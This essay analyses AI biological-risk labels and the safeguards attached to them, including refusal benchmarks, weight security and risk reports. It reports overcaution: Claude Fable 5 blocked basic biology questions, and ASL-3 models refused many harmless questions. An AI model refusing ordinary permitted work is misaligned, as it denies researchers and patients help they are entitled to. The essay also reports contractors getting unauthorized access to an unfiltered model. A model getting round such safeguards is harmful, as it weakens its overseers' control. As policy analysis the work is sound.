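If Mowshowitz is right, a label mostly reflects what the company's staff think about a model. That could still be useful, since they know the model better than anyone. But its value depends on trusting the staff, and a fixed threshold was supposed to make that trust less necessary.

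### The colour-coded terrorism alert

Government warning systems have had the same problem before. In March 2002, the United States introduced a terrorism alert with five levels, from green ("low") through blue, yellow and orange to red ("severe"). Shapiro and Cohen found in *Color Bind* (2007) that by mid-2007 the national level had never dropped below yellow ("elevated") and that the alert had been raised to orange eight times, in some cases for only one industry. In November 2010, the Department of Homeland Security's official page for the alert, *Homeland Security Advisory System* (2010), still showed yellow for the country and orange for airlines.

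Part of the problem was that the presidential directive that set up the system didn't say what a "high" or "severe" risk required, although a government plan from January 2001 had described the kinds of intelligence that would trigger each level. Officials also risked very little by leaving the level at yellow, whereas everyone would remember if they lowered it and an attack followed. Shapiro and Cohen mention that some scholars saw protection from blame as one of the system's real purposes.

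People noticed the warnings but did little about them. In polls from 2003, 73% of respondents could name the current level and 57% thought the system gave useful information, but only 9% had changed their daily routines. Local officials also responded less to later alerts. The police in Phoenix, Arizona, put officers on twelve-hour shifts for the first orange alert but did nothing as unusual for later ones. Utah raised its own state level the first time, then left it at yellow when later national alerts came without specific information.

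An official task force reviewed the system in 2009. Its summary, which Security Debrief published, described public indifference at best and "a disturbing lack of public confidence" at worst. The task force thought a central flaw was that the alert level went up more easily than it came down. It wanted every raised alert to lapse within 15 days unless credible intelligence justified keeping it. Biological-risk labels have no such expiry and stay on until the developer removes them.

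In 2011 the government replaced the colours with a system meant to issue alerts only for specific threats. Grossman (2015), in *The Problem of Warning*, reported that the new system had issued no alerts since it began. There may have been no specific threats to warn about, but this record suggests that a system designed to avoid constant warnings can end up giving none.

The comparison with AI labels is weak in several places. Suspicion of political motives, as well as overuse, damaged the terror alert. In February 2003 the Bush administration lowered the level from orange to yellow so that it could raise it again when the Iraq war began without going to red. By August 2004, 40% of the public thought that increases were at least partly political. Anthropic and OpenAI may have overused their labels, but there is no comparable evidence that they moved them up and down for show.

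The alert also concerned the chance of an attack at a particular time, which ought to fall again. A model's abilities are much more stable. If a model could help a novice in June, it can probably still do so in December, so a permanent label may be correct.

The two schemes also require different people to act. The federal government needed cities and companies to spend their own money on protection, so the alert could work only if they believed it. A developer that issues an AI label commits itself to safeguards, which it can apply whether or not the public pays attention. The 2009 task force judged that even the colour scheme had worked reasonably well for institutions, though it communicated poorly with the public. It counted the institutions' detailed planning for each alert level as a significant success.

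### California's cancer warnings

California's Proposition 65, which voters passed in 1986, is closer to the AI case because it attaches warnings to products. The state now lists about 900 chemicals that cause cancer or reproductive harm, and businesses must warn people about significant exposure to any of them.

For a carcinogen, the warning applies once a lifetime of exposure would give a person more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of cancer. Robinson and colleagues note that the risk from smoking is over 10,000 times greater, and they call the label a "wolf or puppy" warning because it is the same for both risks. Robinson's co-author Viscusi had tested the wording in a survey published in 1988, which asked consumers to imagine the warning on a product such as breakfast cereal. In that survey, 69% thought it meant a risk equal to the one implied by the original warning on cigarette packets.

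So people who took the warning seriously were likely to overestimate the danger. Robinson and colleagues expect that people who see the warning everywhere will learn to ignore it. In their cost-benefit model, a warning helps when it stops people who would be better off without the product, and does harm when it stops people who would be better off with it or worries people who use it anyway. If nobody changes their behaviour, the warning does slight net harm because its only effect is to worry people.

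The cost rule explains how the signs spread. Posting one costs very little, while omitting one can bring a lawsuit. Polsky and Schwarzman (2020), in *The Hidden Success of a Conspicuous Law*, count more than 5,000 enforcement suits and over 22,000 formal notices threatening a suit. The Los Angeles Times (2020) reported a record 829 settlements in 2018, worth $35 million, and found that no public agency checks how many warnings businesses post. A company doesn't need to believe its product is dangerous to post a warning. For the company, M is the cost of a settlement, which has little to do with how much harm the product could cause.

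Missing warnings also mislead. Robinson and colleagues point out that California exempted natural carcinogens in food, such as the aflatoxins in peanuts, so a product without a warning may carry more risk than one with a warning. AI labels have the same problem if a developer never tested a model or never published the result, because the missing label then looks the same as a finding that the model is safe.

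The evidence that Californians learned nothing is not very strong, though. *Awareness of Alcohol and Cancer Risk and the California Proposition 65 Warning* found that 41.6% of people in the state knew of a link between alcohol and cancer, compared with 34.1% in the rest of the country. The old warning signs may have contributed, but Californians could also differ for other reasons. The researchers found no evidence that the state's 2018 update to the signs made a difference.

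The larger objection to the comparison is that Proposition 65 seems to have changed producers' behavior. Silent Spring Institute's *Companies quietly switching out toxic product ingredients in response to California law* (2025) describes 32 interviews with people at large manufacturers and retailers, in which 78% said the law had prompted businesses to reformulate products. The lead researcher said the biggest driving force behind companies' decisions was that they hated the idea of putting a cancer warning on their products. Polsky and Schwarzman call the warning requirement the law's "most reviled feature" and also the source of much of its power. They describe their article as deliberately lopsided because it set out to document the law's benefits without weighing its faults.

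Blood and urine measurements give this account some support, but less than the interviews do. *Trends in NHANES Biomonitored Exposures in California and the United States* (2024) examined 37 chemicals. Levels generally fell across the country whether or not a chemical was on California's list, so it is hard to credit the list. The typical level of bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, fell by 15% after California listed it. Over the same period, the level of bisphenol S, a closely related chemical that was not listed, rose by 20%. Some manufacturers had apparently replaced bisphenol A with bisphenol S.

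A warning that shoppers ignore can therefore still change what companies make. But under Proposition 65, a manufacturer can drop the warning by reducing the chemical far enough, an option AI developers largely lack. An AI label describes the underlying model, so better filters don't remove it. The developer would have to make the model worse at biology, which would make it less useful for the medical research market that developers want to sell to, or show that the model had never crossed the threshold, which requires the kind of expensive trial that developers have less and less reason to run.

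## The case that the labels still do their job

Capability thresholds determine when a company has to start protecting a model, whatever its rivals can do. Developers did not design them to rank models. On this view, it is unsurprising that nearly every leading model now has a label, because the models kept improving while the thresholds stayed roughly the same.

### A fixed line and rising ability

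Call the threshold T and the ability of the best model at a given time a(t). A cautious developer allows a margin m for whatever its tests may have missed, and applies the label once:

a(t) + m ≥ T

If ability keeps rising and the threshold T stays fixed, every new flagship model will eventually get the label. The label then reflects a real change in the whole group, because the leading models used to be below the threshold and are now above it or too close to tell.

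Test scores have risen. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that within a year Claude went from scoring below world-class experts on a virology troubleshooting test to comfortably beating them. In April 2026 SecureBio tested two early versions of GPT-5.5, and both exceeded all its expert scores on tests of biological knowledge. Such scores don't settle whether a novice could do more in a laboratory with a model's help. But after a rise like this, labels on only one flagship in ten would be a better reason for suspicion than the present record.

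The formula also implies that, if ability rises at a steady rate r, a precautionary label is likely to come too early by m/r. If the margin m equals six months of progress, a developer wrongly labels the flagship models released in those six months and correctly labels every later one. The critics' complaint about inherited labels therefore weakens with each stronger release. It keeps some force because nobody knows how large m is, and so nobody can tell which early labels were wrong.

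Zach Stein-Perlman's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, written about three months after the first label, describes the change well. A company can argue that a system is safe because it lacks dangerous abilities, or that it is safe even if it has them. Before May 2025 the companies made the first argument. Once a company labels a model, its case for safety depends on the safeguards. An outsider can therefore use the label to see which argument to check, even though a label on the twentieth model may not show how it differs from the nineteenth.

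### The answer depends on the comparison group

Suppose people are using 100 models, of which 20 leading ones are dangerous and labelled, and 80 older or smaller ones are neither. For a model picked at random from the 100, the label removes all 0.72 bits of uncertainty about whether it is dangerous. The label adds no information about a model picked from the leading 20, because all of them are dangerous and labelled. The label did so badly in the critics' 20-model example partly because that example included no older models.

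Which group matters depends on who is asking. For a customer choosing between this year's flagships, it is the 20. The 100 matter to a cloud company working out which models it must guard against theft, and to a legislator deciding which developers to regulate.

The same thing happens with real models. In Anthropic's February 2026 list, 6 of 19 Claude models were under the ASL-3 standard, so the label could provide up to 0.90 bits of information about each model. Among the nine Claude releases since August 2025 whose status is clear, eight have a label, so the limit falls to 0.50 bits.

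The labels distinguish some models that release dates would not, although a date would usually separate old models from new ones just as well. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 came out on the same day, and only Opus 4 got the label. Claude Haiku 4.5 came out five months later and has no label. Release dates and general test scores also only put models in order, while the label shows where in that order the developer thinks the danger may begin.

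The assumption that the other 80 models are harmless is harder to defend. If 10 of them are dangerous too, the uncertainty across the 100 rises to 0.88 bits, and the label removes only about half of it. Some of those 10 could well be open-weight models. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* puts the best closed models only about four months ahead of open ones in capability. With that gap, open models would have matched the general ability of the first labelled models by about the autumn of 2025, and they count among the 80 unless their developers label them.

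### What developers do after labelling a model

Mowshowitz recalls that thresholds were originally conceived as if-then commitments, in which a company agrees in advance to do Y if X happens. If the company keeps that commitment, a label can be worth having even when it doesn't distinguish one flagship model from another.

At Anthropic, Y consists largely of classifiers, smaller AI systems that check conversations as they happen and block content related to weapons. More powerful classifiers check afterwards for attempts to get round the blocks. When Anthropic first activated ASL-3, Kaplan told TIME that the company was trying to "really narrowly target the most pernicious" misuses. Anthropic also offered rewards to anyone who could defeat all the safeguards at once. By then it had paid one researcher $25,000 for doing so and had fixed the fault.

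OpenAI's approach depends more on watching users over time. Teran, who works on biosecurity at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, explains in *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards* that the company concluded that building a biological weapon would take weeks or months of questions, which gives it a chance to notice a pattern. It blocks requests that have no legitimate purpose, usually gives only general answers to requests that could serve either science or weapons, and answers basic science questions freely. Staff can suspend accounts and, in extreme cases, contact the police. Teran praises OpenAI for taking these precautions without definitive evidence of danger. She leaves open how well the protections would hold up and how quickly OpenAI would catch misuse.

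A label also commits the developer to protecting the model's weights, since a thief who has them can run the model without any filters. Stein-Perlman thought this was where the companies' claims were weakest. On a scale from SL1 to SL5, he judged that the labelled models of 2025 needed SL3, because criminals might steal the weights and then publish them:

- **Anthropic** said it was protected against most attackers, including organised cybercrime groups. But its standard excluded insiders who could get access to the systems that process the weights, an exception the company had added just before it had to meet the standard. Stein-Perlman called this dubious, because an outsider can often get in by hacking an insider.
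- **OpenAI** said it had "sufficiently minimized" the risks and gave no substantive detail. His guess was slightly above SL2.
- **Google DeepMind** said it had reached SL2, which he found entirely believable and too low.
- **xAI** said that outsiders other than states could not steal its critical model information, which he found very implausible.

He was less critical of the filters. Anthropic and OpenAI had published decent evidence that theirs were robust, though in his view it fell short of a full safety case. Google DeepMind had published almost nothing about its own. In 2025, therefore, every company backed its label with some safeguards, but outsiders had good reason to trust those safeguards at only two.

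Weight security also hasn't kept up with the models. In August 2026, Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic was still using ASL-3 precautions, which don't cover attacks by states, even though it had an internal model stronger than Mythos 5.

### Do labelled models refuse more?

Outsiders can test refusals much more easily than security. For *BioTIER*, 15 specialists with doctorates wrote 542 questions. A model should refuse 398 of them when a member of the public asks and should answer the other 144, which are harmless. Between April and June 2026, the researchers asked 52 models from ten developers each question ten times. They counted a response as a refusal if it left out the substance of what the user wanted. On 2 July they tested four of the models again.

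| Model | First-tier status | Share of the 398 risky questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | ASL-3 | 96.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | ASL-3 | Just above 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | ASL-2 | 41.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | ASL-2 | 28.1% |
| GPT-5 | High | 73.4% |
| o3 | Below High | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | High | 67.2% in May, 52.3% in July |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Below the Critical Capability Level, with precautionary safeguards | 45.5% in May, 73.5% in July |

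Anthropic's results are the best evidence that a label changes what a company does. Anthropic released Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 on the same day, yet Opus 4 refused more than three times as often. In September 2025 Anthropic wrote that it had so far applied its biological classifiers only to the Opus 4 family. Ability doesn't seem to explain the difference. Haiku 4.5 came close to the ASL-3 mark on one of the long virology tasks but refused only 41% of the questions. All eight Claude models that refused more than 90% have ASL-3 or equivalent safeguards, or very probably do.

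OpenAI's results suggest the opposite. The labelled GPT-5 refused only 0.3 percentage points more than the unlabelled o3, and the unlabelled o3-pro refused slightly more than either. Models in the GPT-4 series had refused only about 11% to 26%, so the big increase came before the label. OpenAI probably tightened its refusals as its models approached High. Some of what it added afterwards, such as monitoring accounts for months, wouldn't show up in a test of single questions. But this doesn't explain why GPT-5.5 refused 15 percentage points less in July than in May while carrying the same label.

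Gemini 3.1 Pro changed even more, by 28 points in the same weeks. In May none of its refusals came from a filter in Google's developer interface, and by July nearly all of them did. The model had been out for months, and Google is not known to have announced a new biological label for it, so a company can strengthen its safeguards without adding a label.

The test measures a developer's refusal policy, and the researchers warn against drawing broader conclusions from it. They didn't check whether the answers were correct or useful to an attacker, and they didn't try to get around refusals with deceptive prompts or sustained pressure over a long conversation. A model that refuses 95% of plain questions might refuse far fewer from a more determined user.

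Refusals by a few companies also matter less if other capable models will answer. No open-weight model in *BioTIER* refused even half of the risky questions, and the most permissive refused 5.6%. More recently, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reported that Beam refused 64.6% of the same questions, the second-highest rate among 13 models. So 12 of the 13 answered more than a third of them.

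Defenders can reply that a label obliges a company to deal with its own model, and that Anthropic's filters at least prevent Claude from adding to the danger. Stein-Perlman similarly argues that a company only needs to stop its model from being more helpful than the unprotected ones already available. But by that standard, a model's filters lose much of their value once open models catch up with it, perhaps within months.

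### Eleven months without the filters

Refusal tests cover the product that the public uses. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its blocking classifiers had not been running on other platforms, where contractors converse with Claude and rate its answers (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, 2026). The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first activated ASL-3, until April 2026.

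Roughly 50,000 people had access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both blocking and logging, so none of this traffic reached reviewers. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, but Anthropic conceded that many vendors had no screening that could stop even the kind of attacker the CB-1 threshold concerns.

Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything people had typed during those months. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from safety testing. Staff read those 62, along with 30 of the safety tests chosen at random. They found a handful of conversations that could have served either science or weapons, but no clear misuse. An AI search can miss things, especially if someone has disguised what they want, but this is decent evidence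 that the lapse did little harm.

The gap in the filters' coverage counts much more heavily against the link between a label and its safeguards. It opened in the same month as the first ASL-3 label, and for eleven months Anthropic's managers evidently thought the filters covered traffic that they didn't. Anthropic had not considered these platforms as a source of risk in its February 2026 risk report, which it published while the gap was still open. It has since raised its rating of the risk as of February from "very low" to "low".

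The Next Web also described a second failure on the same platforms. A few contractors gained unauthorized access, which for about two weeks included Mythos Preview without its blocking biological classifiers. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes. No one took the model's weights.

Anthropic wrote that finding the eleven-month gap made it more likely that there were similar problems it didn't know about. Mowshowitz agreed this was the right thing to worry about, and was struck by how long such mistakes last and how many conversations they affect.

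The episode still gives defenders of the labels some support. If Anthropic had never applied ASL-3, it would have had no commitment to run the filters, and their absence would not have counted as a failure. Its disclosure also gave other developers a reason to look for the same gap. But outsiders learned of the lapse only because Anthropic found it and chose to publish it. Until outsiders can check for themselves, a label is somewhat better evidence of what a company intends than of what it does.

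### What the safeguards cost biologists

Every filter also stops some people with good reasons to ask. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, whose makers have to grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against. Captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, came from research on snake venom. A request from either project could look a lot like an attacker's.

Most models answered more than 98% of the 144 harmless questions in *BioTIER*, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3% and Claude Opus 4.7 only 78.7%. The researchers found that these wrong refusals clustered around subjects close to the dangerous ones. Sonnet 4.6 consistently refused 23 of the questions on borderline subjects such as pathogen evolution and biosafety rules (38%), but also 10 of those on ordinary subjects such as protein engineering (12%).

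Stricter filters don't have to interfere this much with harmless questions. When Gemini 3.1 Pro began refusing many more of the risky questions, its results on the harmless ones changed by no more than about 2 percentage points.

An AI agent that refuses more often doesn't necessarily refuse the right things. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* describes a test of AI agents on 61 routine research tasks and 46 that concealed a hazard. Across 16 combinations of model and software, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. Many combinations refused routine tasks at least as often as hazardous ones.

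Claude Fable 5 is the case so far in which blocking has most hindered harmless use. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it had "intentionally launched" the model in June with almost all biology queries blocked. 凤凰网's *Anthropic最强AI模型Claude Fable 5拒绝回答基础生物问题* (2026), a Chinese account of tests by The Verge, lists some of the questions that Fable declined, including what a cell membrane is, what causes hay fever and how asthma drugs work. Claude Opus 4.8, which took over when Fable declined, nearly always gave a full answer.

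The block therefore made little difference to a student with hay fever, but it mattered more to people who needed the stronger model. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable refused about 35% of the tasks in one test of long, complex work, after flagging science questions as "cybersecurity or biology". pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* described a swift backlash from AI researchers over the rerouting of questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. This was awkward for Anthropic, which was promoting the model's abilities in drug discovery at the time.

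Anthropic defended the block as the quickest way to release the model safely. It said that building a more precise filter first would have delayed Fable by weeks or months for everyone, including people with no interest in biology. Over the summer the company rewrote the filter's rules to allow more harmless uses, asked experts to comment, and retrained the filter. The new version, announced on 7 August, led to the 85% cut in blocked biology questions. Patients could now ask about laboratory results, and doctors could get more help with clinical work.

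Professional researchers gained much less. Fable still passed questions in fields such as molecular design to a weaker model, Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic admitted that Fable "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development". In the same month, *Claude accelerates protein design* presented results that Anthropic got with its Mythos and Opus models, but acknowledged that the company's most capable model blocked life science research tasks. LatchBio tested the next version, Fable 5.1, which refused all the long biology tasks and nearly all the tasks on developing treatments.

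Anthropic checks the identity of researchers who want access to advanced abilities. By the time of Mythos 5.2 in November, they could apply through the Life Sciences Verification Program, as Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains. This helps the scientists Anthropic approves, but it also lets a private company decide who may use its best model for biology.

However, most of the Fable episode shouldn't count against the first-tier label. Opus 4.8 already had safeguards equivalent to ASL-3, and it answered nearly all the everyday questions that Fable declined. The first-tier threshold did not require Fable's wider block, which Anthropic imposed because it thought Fable was more capable. The results for the ASL-3 models in *BioTIER* are a better guide to the label's own effect on harmless use. Those models refused between about one in nine and one in four of the harmless questions, in a set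 where more than 40% of the questions are deliberately close to dangerous subjects.

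## The case for finer steps or written risk arguments in place of one label

Critics and defenders of the label disagree about the value of a yes-or-no answer, while a third group thinks the evidence is too weak to justify that format. Tests can often support a statement such as "this model probably removes some of a beginner's difficulties", but a developer with one threshold has to decide whether that puts the model above or below it. Anthropic placed Claude Opus 4 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in the same tier, although it judged that Mythos 5.1 was over the threshold and simply could not rule this out for Opus 4.

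Some people in this group want more levels, and others want developers to argue in writing that the risk remaining after their safeguards is acceptable. Developers have begun to do both. The results can be more informative about one company's models than a single label is, but neither approach yet lets an outsider compare two companies.

### A lower level at Google

Until April 2026, Google had one biological threshold, CBRN Uplift Level 1, with an alert threshold slightly before it. In version 3.1 of its framework, Google added a Tracked Capability Level, which covers less serious harm. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) said the new level was meant to spot "potential less extreme risks sooner" in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, a Google DeepMind post updated for the change.

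A model may reach either the tracked level or the alert threshold before the Critical Capability Level, so the two are easy to confuse. The alert is about timing, while the tracked level is about how much harm a model could help cause now. A model that could help only with smaller attacks might stay at the tracked level without ever coming near the critical one.

| | What it marks | What Google does |
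|---|---|---|
| Tracked Capability Level | Uplift that creates a material risk of attacks causing "significant but not severe harm" | Applies safeguards, assesses the remaining risk, and needs internal approval before outside release |
| Alert threshold | The critical level may be reached before the next full assessment | Assesses how close the model is and draws up a response plan |
| Critical Capability Level | Uplift that leads to additional expected harm "at severe scale" | Does everything required at the tracked level and adds a safety case; also recommends a level of security for the weights |

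After an alert, Google may decide that the model is still far from the critical level and move the alert threshold. It cannot do this at the tracked level, where it must show its own governance body that the remaining risk is acceptable.

An extra level could restore much of the information that the first-tier label has lost. When 17 of 18 models have the label, it can provide at most 0.31 bits of information per model. If developers could place nine of those 17 at a lower level and eight at a higher one, the limit would rise to about 1.25 bits. But they would have to know which models belonged at each level, and Google's definitions don't help much. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a staff member at the research organisation GovAI, points out that the two biological levels differ only in the words "significant" and "severe", and that Google doesn't explain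 the distinction.

When Google decides whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable, it may also consider whether a rival's public model has reached the same level with weaker safeguards, since releasing its own would then add less risk. This is a reasonable way to think about harm, but it means that two equally capable Gemini models could get different safeguards if a competitor released such a model in between.

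The public may not learn that a model has reached the tracked level. Google aims to tell governments when a model at a *critical* level poses a material risk that it hasn't mitigated, but it states no similar aim for the tracked level. Even if Google disclosed that a model had reached the tracked level, the public couldn't compare that result with Anthropic's or OpenAI's models, because neither company has an equivalent level for the same kind of harm.

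### Warning levels tied to test results

A June 2026 proposal would set the steps at points a laboratory can measure. It would keep CB-1 and CB-2 as red lines and add warning levels between them, each covering one obstacle to making a weapon.

One argument against relying on a single label is that it pushes developers towards concluding that a model hasn't crossed the threshold, even when everyone involved is honest. No company can ethically test whether its model would let someone build and use a biological weapon from start to finish, so every test covers only part of the task. Because the threshold is defined by the whole task, a developer needs evidence about nearly all of it to conclude that a model has crossed, but can point to a single missing or uncertain part to conclude that it hasn't. Anthropic, for instance, placed Mythos 5 below CB-2 but added safeguards against novel weapons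 anyway, and had no advance commitment specifying when to do so.

The imbalance is real for CB-2, but it fits the first tier much less well because Anthropic's 2025 policy reversed the burden of proof there. That reversal produced the long run of labels the critics complain about. Intermediate levels that escalate on partial evidence could easily produce a similar run at every step.

Under the proposal, a developer would choose its triggers before seeing any results. The triggers could be based on how long people take to finish a task in an uplift trial, or how much an expert has to correct the model's work. As a hypothetical example, a company might promise tighter filters if groups with the model finish in half the time of groups without it. If a result met a trigger, the company would have to explain why it was *not* adding safeguards. The proposal leaves the actual levels to specialists.

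The specialists would have a difficult job, because finer steps need more precise measurements. In Anthropic's trial of Opus 4, the groups were so small that the uplift could have been anywhere from about 1.3 to 6.3 times. On a scale with steps at 2, 3, 4 and 5, the model could have belonged below the lowest step or above the highest. Adding steps doesn't make the trial more accurate, but it does make a mistake less serious. A model on the wrong step gets safeguards that are somewhat too weak or too strong, whereas a mistake about a single threshold can mean no special safeguards at all.

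Progress on one obstacle can also have very different effects on the chance of completing the whole task. Suppose an attack has five stages and a beginner has a 50% chance of completing each. The chance of completing all five is about 3%. A model that makes one stage certain doubles that to about 6%. But if the beginner has no chance of completing one of the other stages, the same help makes no difference. A developer that tracks each obstacle separately would raise the warning level in both cases.

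Outsiders could compare two developers by these levels only if both ran the same trial. A company that chose its own task could make its model look safer by giving the control group better tools or by recruiting people who were already fairly skilled. With a shared task, similar participants and the same time limit, completion times would be far easier to compare than adjectives such as "significant". Under the proposal, each company would commit itself in advance, which is useful, but companies wouldn't have to agree on a trial.

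### Written arguments in place of lists

Until Anthropic rewrote its policy on 24 February 2026, the policy attached a list of required safeguards to each AI Safety Level (ASL). In Appendix B of the current version, Anthropic calls such lists "overly rigid" for future models. It prefers to specify what kind of argument a developer should make about the risk and which attackers the argument should cover. Anthropic still uses the name ASL-3 for its existing safeguards.

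For known biological and chemical weapons, the argument has to show that individuals and fairly small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether by using the product or by stealing the weights. Anthropic expects this to require precautions against opportunistic theft, plus either restrictions that attackers can't reliably bypass or quick detection of misuse. A developer could presumably meet the standard with a method nobody had thought of when the policy was written. If the policy were a fixed list instead, the developer could complete every item and still leave open a route that whoever wrote the list had missed.

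However, the strong argument is a recommendation to the whole industry. Anthropic itself unconditionally promises to keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3. It expects to meet the recommendation for known weapons at all times but doesn't guarantee this, because attackers adapt. It generally separates promises from recommendations because total risk depends on every developer. If one company stopped to add protections while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace.

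*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for GovAI's blog, lists another reason Anthropic gave for the change. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a higher threshold could require very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it. A written assessment should make it easier to be candid, since Anthropic can admit to a risk without automatically stopping work.

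Replacing a label with written risk arguments makes the standard vague. Anthropic concedes that developers may differ greatly over what counts as a good risk assessment. For now, each company judges its own arguments. Anthropic would prefer that third parties decide which companies must make these arguments and which arguments are good enough, with countries agreeing on common standards of evidence.

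### What "very low" and "low" mean

Anthropic now publishes a written argument about risk, called a Risk Report, every three to six months. In it, the company describes how each kind of attack might happen, what its models can do, which safeguards are running and how much risk remains, and must explain why the benefits justify that risk. Anthropic also grades the remaining risk, for example as "very low" or "low".

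A grade can change in response to events that leave a label unchanged. For example, Anthropic raised its February grade for known weapons to "low" because of the lapse in contractor filters that The Next Web reported. The models and their ASL-3 label stayed the same, but Anthropic's knowledge of how well it was protecting the models had changed, and that knowledge is important for judging the actual danger. The correction came about six months after the original grade, however.

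A grade applies to a type of threat and usually covers many models. Anthropic assessed known and novel weapons separately in its February report, and its policy allows it to analyse similar models together. The grade therefore doesn't help much to distinguish a company's dangerous models from its safer ones, which is what the critics wanted the label to do.

The boundaries between grades are also unclear. Reviewing the August report, Mowshowitz wrote that there seems to be no strict definition separating "very low", "low" and "medium", so the conclusion ends up "kind of vibey", but still thought "low, but not negligible" a reasonable summary of the biological risk for now. The scale is also hardly finer than the label, because so few grades are in use. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the same document, notes that two of the four threats had moved up in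 severity but neither had passed "low".

The reasoning behind a grade is more useful than the grade. According to Mowshowitz's account of the August report, Anthropic broke the chance of a deliberately designed catastrophe, much worse than COVID-19, into parts:

- It gave each hostile actor a 1% to 10% chance of making the attempt.
- It gave each attempt a 1% to 10% chance of success.
- It gave a successful weapon a 5% to 20% chance per decade of being used.

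Multiplying the low figures gives 1 in 200,000 for one actor, and multiplying the high ones gives 1 in 500, which is 400 times as high. With ten such actors, the results match the range of estimates Anthropic cited, from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade.

Mowshowitz thinks several of these figures are too low, especially the chance of use, because a weapon can escape by accident. He also objects to treating the top of the range as cautious when the whole model is so uncertain. Readers can side with him or with Anthropic on each figure and work out what difference it makes, which they couldn't do with only an ASL-3 label.

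Comparing companies this way requires a second company to publish the same sort of analysis. Williams and Freund wrote that no other frontier developer gave a structured explanation of its decisions to proceed. They also thought the contents of the published analysis broadly matched what companies are expected to report in California and under the EU's code of practice, so other companies may come to publish comparable documents. Even then, "low" at one company could mean "medium" at another unless both defined their terms.

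### Rules that change before a release

Mowshowitz thinks a company that rewrites its rules when a release is near loses much of the benefit of setting them in advance. He wants a much higher bar for changes made in response to a pending event. He would still let companies loosen their rules, because otherwise they would only agree to weak ones.

Anthropic's record gives him some grounds for concern. Between 24 February and 8 July 2026, Anthropic issued five versions of its policy. The version of 26 May revised the definition of CB-2, and in June the company released Mythos 5, which it placed below that threshold. In May 2025, it had narrowed the ASL-3 security standard eight days before it first had to meet that standard. The timing doesn't show that Anthropic made either change because of a release. Anthropic said the 2026 revision fit the threat it was worried about more closely, but outsiders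 still can't tell whether such a change corrects the policy or just suits the company.

Williams and Freund are more forgiving of Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, which dropped an implied promise to pause if the company couldn't keep risks acceptable. Their first reaction was rather negative, but they came to accept the change, partly because the old promise had an escape clause that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors didn't match them. If Anthropic had kept the promise and used the clause, it would have been tempted to argue that its own models added little risk even when they added a lot. Williams and Freund think honesty about the limits is better than a promise the company wouldn't keep, though they worry that other developers will copy the weaker commitments without copying the new reports.

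That is a fair defence of dropping the promise, but written arguments are even easier to loosen than thresholds. Anthropic records each policy change in a public changelog, so outsiders can see when a threshold changes. If its executives accept a slightly weaker argument from one Risk Report to the next, there may be no rule change to record.

### What an outside reviewer can check

An independent reviewer could notice if a risk argument was getting weaker. Under Anthropic's policy, reviewers must know how tests of dangerous abilities can mislead and must have no financial interest in the company. They may publish their criticisms, and they also judge whether the public version of the argument leaves out anything important.

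The policy rarely requires such a review, though. Anthropic must commission one only if a report both covers a model that has crossed its threshold for automating AI research and has significant redactions in its public version. Neither condition concerns biology, so a model could be extremely helpful to would-be attackers without making a review compulsory. Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees Anthropic, has also been able to ask for a review, but Mowshowitz reported that it hadn't done so for the August report.

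In a voluntary review, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, used non-public material to examine the February report's section on automated research. It concluded that the report didn't adequately support Anthropic's claim that the risk was very low. The finding doesn't apply to biology, but it shows that a reviewer with inside access can disagree in public, and that a confident risk rating can lack adequate support even when it comes with a long written argument.

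For biology, SecureBio has reviewed one of Anthropic's Risk Reports. According to SecureBio, the reviewer sees all the non-public data that went into the company's decision and gets answers to follow-up questions. With that access, the reviewer can check whether the conclusion follows from the evidence, which readers of a redacted report often can't do.

Reviewing a company's documents isn't enough to reveal evidence that the company doesn't have. A reviewer could have read every document behind the February grade and agreed with it without learning of the gap in the contractor filters, because Anthropic didn't know about the gap either.

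When SecureBio tests a model itself, the results are better evidence about what the model can do than a review of the developer's own numbers. SecureBio asks for a version without safety filters, chooses its own methods and keeps some tasks secret so that it can detect whether the model has seen the others. Developers may point out confidential business information before publication but can't remove unfavourable results. SecureBio sometimes takes money from companies to cover its costs, but it discloses this and never lets payment depend on the findings.

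Such tests don't happen for every major release. Anthropic gave outside groups a near-final version of Mythos 5.1 to assess for other dangers, such as acting without human control, but disclosed no independent assessment of chemical or biological risk.

### What the model reports leave out

People without inside access have to rely on the safety documents that developers publish with their models. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for what these documents should contain, starting with chemical and biological benchmarks, which are sets of questions used to score a model. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Their checklist includes how many questions a test has, how the answers were graded, how well human experts score and what result would have changed the conclusion.

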